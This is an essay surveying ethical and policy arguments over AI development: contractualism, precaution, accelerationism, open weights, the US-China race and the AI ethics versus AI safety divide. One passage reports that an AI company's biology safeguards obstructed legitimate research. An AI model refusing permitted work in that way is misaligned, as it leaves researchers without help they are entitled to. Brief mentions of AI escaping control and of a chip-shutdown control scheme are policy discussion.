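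The ex ante view gives more guidance about extinction, but not all of it favours safety. A 1 per cent chance of immediate death takes 0.6 years off the life expectancy of a healthy 20-year-old with 60 years to live, and she loses very little by waiting for a safer system, so she can object to an early launch. But somebody who will die within the year can object to a delay if an early launch would offer, say, a 50 per cent chance of a cure.

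Rethink Priorities describes a similar conflict. Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance. Protecting the 200 would prevent two expected deaths, while protecting Amy would prevent only half of one. But on the ex ante view, Amy should probably be protected, because her claim is much stronger than any other individual's. If the dying patient is like Amy, his claim to an early launch could outweigh everyone else's 1 per cent risk. To avoid that conclusion, a contractualist has to say that putting people in danger is harder to justify than leaving them in it.

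### Malaria nets before extinction

Amy's case is part of an argument about charity that goes against AI safety. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for bed nets, reduces some people's chance of dying by a meaningful amount, while a donation to prevent extinction reduces everyone's chance by a tiny amount. The essay concludes that nets should come first, because a contractualist cannot add up the tiny benefits. Counting future people doesn't change this conclusion, since any particular future person is so unlikely to exist that their claim is close to zero.

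The same reasoning applies to the foundation with $10 million. Grant A lowered everyone's risk of dying by one in ten million, and grant B saved 2,000 people. If those 2,000 are spread unpredictably across a region of 2 million, each person there gains a one-in-1,000 chance of being saved, which is 10,000 times as much as anybody gains from grant A. An ex ante contractualist would still choose grant B if we counted future generations or tripled grant A's effect.

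Rethink Priorities accepts that AI could be an exception. Contractualism would also favour safety work if the danger to people now alive were high enough and money reduced it enough. But Rethink Priorities doubts that most people should believe such figures. Shulman and Thornley expect their package for governments to cut total catastrophic risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The package would give each person about the same benefit as grant B gives people in its region, but would cost up to 40,000 times as much.

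Readers of the essay objected that the ex ante view treats unidentified victims unfairly. In one example, a missile will certainly kill a man alone in a field, and another will kill 1,000 city dwellers, though nobody knows which ones. If the cities are large enough, each resident's risk is small, so on the ex ante view we should save the man instead, which hardly anyone would accept. The view also weakens the case for bed nets. Nobody knows which child a net will save, so a very expensive cure for one identified patient might have a stronger claim.

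The philosopher Bob Fischer, who wrote the essay with an anonymous colleague, calls this problem "bad but not a dealbreaker". He would use contractualism as one moral view among several, and he cites Emma Curran's argument that the ex post view favours helping people in present need over reducing existential risk. Someone who rejects utilitarianism may therefore have less reason to fund AI safety than a utilitarian. But the donor in Fischer's essay created neither malaria nor AI, whereas a developer creates the danger that safety work is meant to reduce. A contractualist could consistently give to AMF rather than to AI safety and still hold that the developer must not launch.

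### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. A driver taking an injured passenger to hospital may not run over a pedestrian on the way, even if the passenger will die without treatment. By the same reasoning, a developer whose system kills people does something worse than a developer whose caution lets people die of diseases the developer did not cause.

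People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about when to launch an AI if they disagree about how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose that launching now instead of next year would save 40 million of them, but that another year of safety work would cut the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. Launching now would then cause 20 million additional expected deaths. The developer should launch now if all deaths count equally, but wait if a death it causes counts more than twice as much as one it fails to prevent.

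Utilitarians reject the distinction between killing and letting die, since the victim dies either way. Supporters of faster AI development can also accept the distinction and use it to argue against a government ban. A government that stops a company from offering a cure is doing something to the patients, and blocking a rescue seems closer to killing than declining to attempt one does.

Whether it is wrong to stop a rescue depends on whether the rescue endangers anyone else. A driver speeding to save a passenger's life may endanger a pedestrian. Police who stop that driver do not kill the passenger, who had no right to be saved at the pedestrian's expense. If the road were empty, stopping the car would be a serious wrong. The same reasoning supports a ban on AI systems that put other people in real danger, even if those systems could save lives, and counts against a ban on harmless ones.

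AI is also unusual because the people at risk are mostly the same people who might benefit. That makes launching superintelligence more like surgery than like running over a stranger. Surgeons sometimes operate without consent, but only when the patient cannot give it, such as when he is unconscious. Most of the people whom superintelligence would endanger can give or refuse consent.

Companies often say that if they do not build a dangerous system, somebody else will. Häggström lists this among the likely reasons for their behaviour but denies that it excuses them. It could be a good excuse if only outcomes matter, because holding back would save nobody, but it is weaker if causing deaths is especially wrong. A hired killer, for example, cannot defend himself by saying that his client would have hired someone else. A company would have a better defence if its system were safer than the one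 a rival would have launched, and if launching it kept the rival's system off the market.

### Precaution in both directions

The weak version of the precautionary principle says that uncertainty about a serious or irreversible harm is no excuse for failing to take reasonable measures against it. Few people object to that. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) attacks a stronger version, which he describes as putting the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requiring regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* adds that the strong version is not limited to serious or irreversible damage.

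Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle leads "in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so the principle forbids them all. Superintelligence is a clear example, since people could die whether developers launch it or pause.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the principle as a rule that firms must investigate the dangers of their products and bear the burden of proving them safe. Häggström likewise argues that AI developers must convincingly demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small. Such a rule avoids paralysis because it applies to those who introduce a hazard, not those who delay a benefit. But this distinction assumes that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so it will not persuade critics who think the two are equally bad.

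Sunstein himself supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the worst dangers when nobody can assign probabilities to them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this principle would justify regulating AI before the evidence is conclusive. The paper also cites a European Union court that interpreted precaution as putting public health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests. That ranking gives less guidance when delaying AI would also lead to deaths, because public health is then a reason both for and against delay.

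In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule, based on work by John Rawls. It tells us to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under these conditions:

- We have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- We care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end in a way we cannot accept.
- The outcomes we are considering are realistic.

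AI comes close to meeting three of the principle's conditions. Estimates of the risk vary enormously and are not based on any record of similar events, although someone who trusts expert forecasts could use them in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Extinction is an unacceptable outcome. The threat must also be realistic. Hopster notes that scholars of the principle agree that it excludes far-fetched fantasies, but AI catastrophe is hard to dismiss as far-fetched when the heads of leading AI companies warn of it.

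The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy young person might care relatively little about what superintelligence could add to a life that is already good. A dying patient cares a great deal, because the cautious option guarantees him only an early death. Narrower AI tools could change this if they delivered most of the cures. A short delay also comes closer to meeting the condition than a permanent ban, because it sacrifices less.

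Gardiner's rule also needs the cautious option to have a better worst outcome than the others. If humanity could go extinct during a pause, for example from an engineered pandemic, then pausing and continuing have the same worst outcome. We would then have to compare how likely each is to lead to extinction, which requires the probabilities the rule was meant to avoid. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule and argues that a variety of practices from navigation better capture our intuitions about precaution.

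### Two conditions for superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which combines precaution with consent. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. More than 70,000 people have signed the statement.

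The requirement for scientific consensus puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. The requirement for public buy-in makes development depend on a form of collective consent. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, complains in its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), that no developer "has been asking humanity if this is OK". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, says it is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the scientific condition better than the public one. Even if every expert thought superintelligence safe, the public could still refuse it, perhaps because people did not want machines to replace them at work.

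The Statement does not define how safe is safe enough, whose support counts or how much is needed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, discusses the resulting dispute in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that he could not see how research would continue if developers had to prove superintelligence safe first. He also feared that enforcement would need a global body with almost unchecked power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

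Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. One of his readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably very few had when they first spread, but neither fire nor mobile phones threatened to kill everyone at once.

The Statement requires public support for lifting the prohibition but not for imposing it. A patient who would rather take the risk than wait cannot veto the prohibition. People who think causing deaths is worse than allowing them can defend this difference, but for those who count all deaths equally, a prohibition needs public consent as much as a launch does.

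## What do those who put growth, freedom or national advantage first argue?

People oppose a ban on superintelligence for different reasons. Some expect faster AI development to bring growth and cures. Others fear what governments or a few companies would do with the power to decide who may build AI. The US administration worries most about falling behind China. Most of these opponents want to avoid catastrophe, but they consider it unlikely or expect the measures against it to do more harm than good. They therefore disagree with those who put AI safety (in the narrow sense) first partly about forecasts.

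### Growth, and whether delay is murder

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, one of the best-known cases for speeding up technology, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) holds that "everything good is downstream of growth". He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going for ever. His accelerationism covers all technology, not only AI. An online movement with similar aims is called effective accelerationism, or e/acc.

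He trusts markets to choose which technologies to build. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, while everyone else gets the rest. But AI companies don't bear all the risk they create either, as Jones pointed out, so the estimate doesn't show that they take the right amount of risk.

Andreessen also writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths a blocked AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Murder normally means killing someone deliberately. A regulator who delays a system for discovering drugs doesn't intend anyone's death, and the disease kills the patient. If failing to speed up a cure were murder, an investor who backed an advertising start-up instead of a cancer laboratory would be guilty too. The accusation fits better when a government blocks a treatment that willing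 patients want and that endangers nobody else.

Even if we count a death from delay exactly like a killing, it doesn't follow that every delay is wrong, because a premature launch can also kill people. If AI would prevent a tenth of the world's 62 million annual deaths, and Anthropic's six-week training delay postponed all of that benefit by six weeks, the delay would lead to about 700,000 deaths. It would still save more lives than were lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one in 11,000.

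Fortune (2023) responded to the manifesto by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. The question was fair then, but Anthropic's biology safeguards have since obstructed legitimate research, so caution does harm even when nobody can name the patients affected. Mowshowitz (2026) makes an equally severe accusation from the opposite side in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, calling it "deontologically evil" to build something that might kill everyone, meaning that it is wrong even if the expected results are good.

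Matthew Barnett, who questioned whether AI successors would be a loss, argues more carefully for acceleration in 2024 entries in a running thread, *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (Barnett, 2020). He expects AI systems to eventually replace human researchers and so speed up medical progress. This strengthens the economic case for automating all work, including science. If software can do research, the number of researchers no longer depends on births, and the shrinking populations that worry Andreessen no longer matter for growth. Andreessen, however, expects human workers to stay in demand whatever machines can do.

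Barnett is optimistic about the risk for several reasons. He doubts that any single AI system will become strong enough to overthrow governments, and expects even unaligned systems to seek legal rights and trade with us. After dozens of hours of testing GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, he judged it more ethical than many humans. He also thinks people could align a slightly superhuman system, use it to help align a smarter one, and so on, because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. Ryan Greenblatt objected in the same thread that researchers had tried such a chain with existing models and found that it did not help with the sort of training used for ChatGPT.

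Barnett would refuse to cure ageing if doing so raised the probability of extinction by 40 percentage points, so he accepts that there is a limit. He disputes how close we are to it, and evidence on that could change his mind. He also chooses to give substantial weight to people alive today, and no experiment could show that choice to be a mistake.

Andreessen is harder to persuade. He believes more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created. Extinction is an exception, because nobody would be left to invent the solution. Evidence that narrower medical tools could deliver the same cures would weaken his argument about saving lives, but he also wants 50 billion people on Earth, settlements on other planets and "leaps into the unknown". Someone who values expansion and adventure for their own sake could agree that a slower path is safer and still not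 want to take it.

### Freedom and the cost of restrictions

Supporters of permissionless innovation think people should be free to build and share new technology without asking for approval first. In AI, the main test case is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the model.

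The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a moderate form of this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and people to remain in control. If they are right, discrimination, mass surveillance, job losses and concentrated power matter much more than a machine takeover. These harms belong to AI safety in the broad sense, and the essay supports regulating them. It describes how Cruise, a self-driving car company with a poor safety record, fell behind the more cautious Waymo partly because it lost its licence.

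Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on open weights. They prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their example is phishing, sending deceptive emails to steal passwords. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a thief, so a safeguard inside the model will either block honest work or miss the crime. Email filters and secure browsers protect people whichever model the thief uses.

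The two strategies can undermine each other. A superintelligence might be easier to contain if only a few organisations could build one, but those few would hold great power over everyone else, and a flaw in one widely used model would affect everything that relied on it. Publishing models spreads power and helps defenders, but it could also release one that nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think policymakers can settle this with cost-benefit analysis, because no similar past events exist from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show it to be zero.

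Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to a principle of liberal democracy: the state should not restrict people's freedom on the strength of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They admit that nobody knows how to quantify the harm of violating it. Their preference for resilience thus depends partly on a judgement that restrictions do great harm, and the uncertainty they stress applies to that judgement too. The principle also protects developers from restrictions based on the disputed belief that AI is dangerous, but does not protect people who reasonably reject the belief that it is safe and will bear the risk if the developer goes ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the government that restricts AI, whereas Häggström put it on the company that launches it.

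In a 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they describe three features that make an intervention harder to justify:

- It restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a toolmaker whose product criminals misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

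Opponents of AI restrictions point out that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible. Nuclear weapons are a precedent for the other side, because controls have slowed their spread. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a bomb needs enriched uranium, while AI has no ingredient that is as hard to get around. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions that exempt them delay the spread of a capability by only months, while restrictions that cover them would need permanent government control over what people may publish.

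Those months may still be worth having. The sequel accepts that voluntary pre-release testing could give defenders time to prepare, and it treats export controls on chips as a modest measure. It also concedes that the US government is bad at the patient, ordinary policymaking that resilience requires. Hospitals, schools and power grids remain poorly defended. If they need years to prepare and dangerous open models arrive within months, resilience will also fail, at least for a while.

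In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs, but that the more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. In case they are wrong, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be ready to change course, and they acknowledge that releasing open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. Proof that AI was helping attackers more than defenders, or that systems were escaping control, should therefore change their conclusion. Even their principle of liberty would then permit more restrictions, since fewer reasonable people could reject the case for them. Such proof would not persuade someone who considers publishing software an absolute right.

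### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to keep growth and freedom without ignoring the danger. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), a reply to Andreessen, he agreed that technology could make the future vastly better, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit will not by itself lead to the right direction. He called his alternative d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means speeding up protective technologies more than those that help attackers.

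Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices can detect the virus from a single breath, and within weeks any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine from published instructions. Most people filter their air, and the disease disappears after two months without a lockdown. Nobody has to trust a central authority, and the same tools are useful even if AI never helps anyone build a weapon.

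He argues that each part of the combination is necessary. Without defence, the strongest attacker or a self-appointed protector eventually takes over. Without decentralisation, the people in charge may be the danger. If society merely slows down, it loses the benefits of progress, and those who cheat get ahead. He accepts that slowing down can work for a time, as it has with nuclear non-proliferation.

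Some technologies are not clearly defensive. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both the owner who wants to fix them and the thief who wants to use them. The objection Buterin found most compelling was that AI might match humans within three years and far surpass them three years later, which would leave too little time to build the defences. He responded by proposing two kinds of regulation. He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a disaster, so that they have a reason to secure it.

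If that proved too weak, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not switch off a rival's chips and keep their own running. This is a clever way to limit the abuse of power, but it would work only if nearly all manufacturers took part. Armed forces might also exempt themselves, and he considers them the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

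Buterin's tone has since changed. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reported in November that Buterin thought trying to slow AI was hopeless and feared that safety would protect only a few. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* lists his current remedies as open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight. In 2025 he said that warning signs from near-superintelligent systems would be a reason to slow down. He would give less weight to evidence that a particular company was trustworthy, because he wants protection that works whoever is in charge.

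### The race with China

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he accepted that AI needs some regulation but wanted to keep the US lead over China, because "whoever wins AI wins". He also said winning would help deal with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some guardrails" too, but said that if the US lost its lead, national security would be threatened.

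Trump has since gone further. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that he dismissed talk of extinction, and Porter's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders* (2026) describes him praising the "riches" that AI brings. The argument about China matters most to those who, like Johnson, take the danger seriously and still want to race, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary doesn't need that argument to justify speed.

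They depend on two premises: that a Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk of an accident, and that the United States cannot get China to slow down too. To see how the premises work together, take a made-up example in which the chance of a global catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries race, 6 per cent if only one does and 2 per cent if neither does. Each country has a 50 per cent chance of taking the lead if they behave alike, but a country that races alone has an 80 per cent chance. If a catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm and a Chinese lead as 20, the expected harm to the United States is as follows.

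| | China races | China slows down |
|---|---|---|
| United States races | 20 | 10 |
| United States slows down | 22 | 12 |

The United States does better by racing, whatever China does. If China's leaders feel the same way about an American lead, they will race too, and both countries will end up with 20 units of harm when they could have had 12. Slowing down alone is better only for people who think a Chinese lead is less than about 13 per cent as bad as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, 13 per cent is about a billion deaths, so the argument for racing alone depends on a very grim view of Chinese leadership or a smaller estimate of the accident risk.

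The strongest argument against an agreement to slow down is that the two sides are not evenly matched. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of leading if both countries race, but only 50 per cent if both slow down, because the pause lets China catch up. If a Chinese lead would be a loss of 20 units, an agreement would still be worthwhile, because it would cut expected losses from accidents by 8 units and raise expected losses from a Chinese lead by 6. It would stop being worthwhile if a Chinese lead would be a loss of more than about 27 units. People who accept every probability in the example could therefore still disagree about whether to sign, because they disagree about how bad a Chinese lead would be.

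It is an open question whether restraint can be mutual. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged global cooperation unlikely before a major incident, though China was pursuing its own rules for AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Xi Jinping's September visit, and its full title includes the advice not to count the two leaders out either. Chips like Buterin's would reduce the need for trust, because neither country could keep its industrial machines running while the other's were idle.

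Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries have much reason to race where accidents are concerned, because a country that adopts unsafe AI in its hospitals or factories mostly hurts its own people. They point out that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. This is reassuring about everyday uses, but they exclude military AI from their analysis, and the argument does not apply to an accident that would kill everyone, including people outside the country that caused it.

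Safety-minded companies sometimes argue as governments do. The blogger Scott Alexander favours a coordinated global pause, which he introduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. He also wants to keep a fallback, Plan C, in which careful companies race ahead, use their lead to make a powerful system safe and release it just before reckless rivals catch up. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that Plan C is functionally the same as the nationalist plan, because in both cases people decide that they are the good guys and so must build the dangerous thing first. Their rivals can reason the same way, which partly explains Buterin's sympathy for open-weight developers in China and elsewhere.

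A supporter of the race can answer that some governments are worse than others, even if they all reason the same way. But this supports racing only if the lead lasts long enough to be useful. If rivals can match the best models within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, the United States might take all the extra risk and gain very little time for safety work. Proof that leads are so short, or a reliable way to check that China had slowed down, should matter a lot to Johnson. Neither would persuade someone who values American primacy for its own sake and would refuse equal standing with China even if it were safer for both countries.

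## What do those who put present harms and fair access first argue?

Researchers in AI ethics, a field that studies what AI systems do to people today, also object to putting catastrophe first, but few of them want faster development. They want companies and governments to deal first with discrimination, the exploitation of workers, surveillance and the power of a few large firms. These harms belong to AI safety in the broad sense, so the dispute is about which part of safety should come first. Other critics, many of them in poorer countries, worry most about having no access to AI.

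### Harms that are already happening

In 2018, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about fewer than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them was wrong about 35 per cent of darker-skinned women. The researchers could measure this disparity directly and did not have to forecast it.

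Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to TIME, the institute investigates the AI industry's dependence on badly paid workers without secure jobs, many of them in poorer countries. Gebru thinks people like to imagine that no humans are involved, and calls this "part of a concerted effort to hide what's going on".

Ethicists give present harms priority because these harms are certain, are happening now and fall mostly on people with little say over AI. Certainty alone does not justify this priority, because a calculation of expected harm already includes it. A further reason is needed, usually a value. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, find mainly prioritarian or egalitarian values in AI ethics and mainly utilitarian ones in research on catastrophe. Egalitarians, unlike prioritarians, object to inequality itself.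 Many ethicists also appeal to justice, which requires institutions to treat people fairly, and to accountability, which requires those who cause harm to answer for it.

Suppose the foundation with $10 million could pay for an audit that stops welfare offices from wrongly cutting off 10,000 families. Grant A, which lowered the risk of extinction, would save 800 living people in expectation. The audit does more good only if a wrongful cut-off is at least about a twelfth as bad as a death. Someone who puts justice first may refuse to make that comparison, because the offices owe these families fair treatment whatever the money could achieve elsewhere. This is a powerful argument about what the welfare offices must do, but it is weaker as advice to the foundation, which has not wronged the families and owes them no more than it owes anyone else.

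Human extinction would also kill the people with the least say over AI. A farmer in Malawi has no more influence over the launch of a superintelligence than over the design of a face-recognition program, so concern for the powerless is not by itself a reason to put present harms first.

### The ideas behind the race for AGI

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the values of the people trying to build AGI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to enhance humans with technology, and effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

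DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their argument, tracing the values behind AGI to Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century movement that tried to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres believe that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for poor and disabled people remain widespread among those building AGI. They conclude that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability. They would prefer well-defined systems with a limited purpose.

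According to Häggström (2024) in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Torres distrusts even those who want to slow AI down, expecting them to rejoin the race once they believe they have solved alignment. Häggström finds some support for this suspicion, because the heads of the three leading AI companies signed a warning about extinction in 2023 and then kept racing. But he accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton unfairly. They cite his view that superintelligence threatens humanity more seriously than bias does, but leave out the end of his sentence, where he says that people must urgently confront bias too.

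The origin of an idea does not show whether it is true. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that the label explains anything about the loosely connected beliefs it groups together. The basic case for preventing extinction can rest on the lives of people alive now, without relying on any of the seven movements the label covers. The criticism is stronger when applied to how institutions set priorities. Bristow and colleagues describe a common complaint that researchers on catastrophe come from a narrow range of backgrounds and may overlook what matters to everyone else. That is a good reason to involve other people in the decisions, even if the danger is real.

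Both sides also explain their opponents' views psychologically. Some ethicists suspect that members of the elite worry about extinction because it is the only AI harm likely to reach them. Häggström speculates that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to understand a danger that would kill everybody. Both explanations may be partly right, but neither is evidence of how large the danger is.

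People who put present harms first and people who put safety first can support similar policies. Gebru and Torres want developers to abandon AGI because they reject the vision behind it, while supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence want to prohibit superintelligence mainly because they fear it. Both could support building narrower tools instead.

### Numbers, rights and a future that people can choose

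AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated systems, makes a more moderate criticism. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), accepts that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks, but objects to how longtermists and effective altruists reason about them.

They first criticise technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along a path nobody can change. They argue that people who assume AGI is coming anyway stop asking what kinds of AI they want and ask only how to align it. This criticism fits some company leaders well, but not those who want to ban superintelligence, who plainly think people can still choose. AI has also advanced a great deal since the paper appeared. Very powerful systems are less speculative as a result, but that doesn't make them any more inevitable.

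The paper also criticises longtermists for false precision. They multiply the value of the far future by probabilities that are only personal judgements, whereas repeated tosses can show how often a coin lands heads. Loi and colleagues suspect that such methods also favour dangers that are easy to model. They describe a different path to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity then cannot deal with threats to its survival.

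Jones's budget model gives results ranging from nothing to half of GDP, which supports the complaint about precision. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to choose a budget, and if it chooses zero, it is treating the risk as negligible. Loi and colleagues also make an estimate when they call their path about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI. If each of its three steps had a one-in-five chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a 0.8 per cent chance of happening. That is eight times the minimum risk of AI catastrophe that Greaves and MacAskill assumed for this century, though a threat to survival would still have to appear before extinction could follow. These figures are invented, but they show why someone who cares only about extinction should not ignore human rights.

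The last objection is that calculations about preventing extinction are not neutral, even though they look impartial because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Loi and colleagues argue that these calculations leave out dignity and justice because they are hard to quantify. They prefer an approach that puts rights first, in which benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

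This is a real alternative to utilitarianism, but it doesn't always favour present harms. People may also have a right not to be put at serious risk without their consent, as Häggström's taxi example suggested. Häggström has since become less keen on using longtermism in public debate, and would rather stress that AI could kill us and our families within years. AlgorithmWatch's objection to counting endless future generations doesn't apply to that argument.

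The remaining disagreement is largely empirical. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist, dismisses existential risk from AI as a "ghost story". Bristow and colleagues consider the camps' views on how likely uncontrollable AI is to be one of the main differences between them, because those views also affect how they think money should be spent. If Whittaker is right, neither set of values justifies spending on narrow AI safety. If the risk is several per cent, a prioritarian has a strong reason to reduce it, since the victims would include all of the world's poorest people.

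### Do the two camps compete?

In 2023, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and argues against it. Häggström looked for similar demands from researchers who study catastrophic risks and found few. He concludes that calls for the other side to be quiet come mostly from AI ethics, though he admits that his own sympathies lie mainly with narrow AI safety.

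Warnings about extinction could draw attention away from AI ethics if the total amount of attention is fixed, but they might also make people take every kind of AI risk more seriously. Häggström cites a study by Erich Grunewald, who found that AI ethics gained attention and resources after existential risk made headlines in spring 2023. ChatGPT had already made the whole subject more prominent by then, so the warnings may not have caused the increase.

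Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and then a check with a language model. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. Their safety category includes loss of control but also more ordinary work on making models reliable.

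They then mapped who had co-written papers, leaving out authors with only one paper. Of the collaborations involving safety researchers, 73.5 per cent were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent. Overall, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if two groups of similar size paired up at random.

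The divide may be less sharp than this suggests. The three percentages are consistent only if there are two groups, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left out authors who work in both fields or assigned each of them to one side. These authors make up 2,328 of the 4,564 on the map. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields depends on very few people, because 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields pass through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of that dependence comes from the structure of the whole network rather than the split between safety and ethics.

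People can work separately on present harms and existential risk without competing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

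The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

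After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, only the two results in the top row and the +0.18 were statistically significant. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed the usual significance threshold and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

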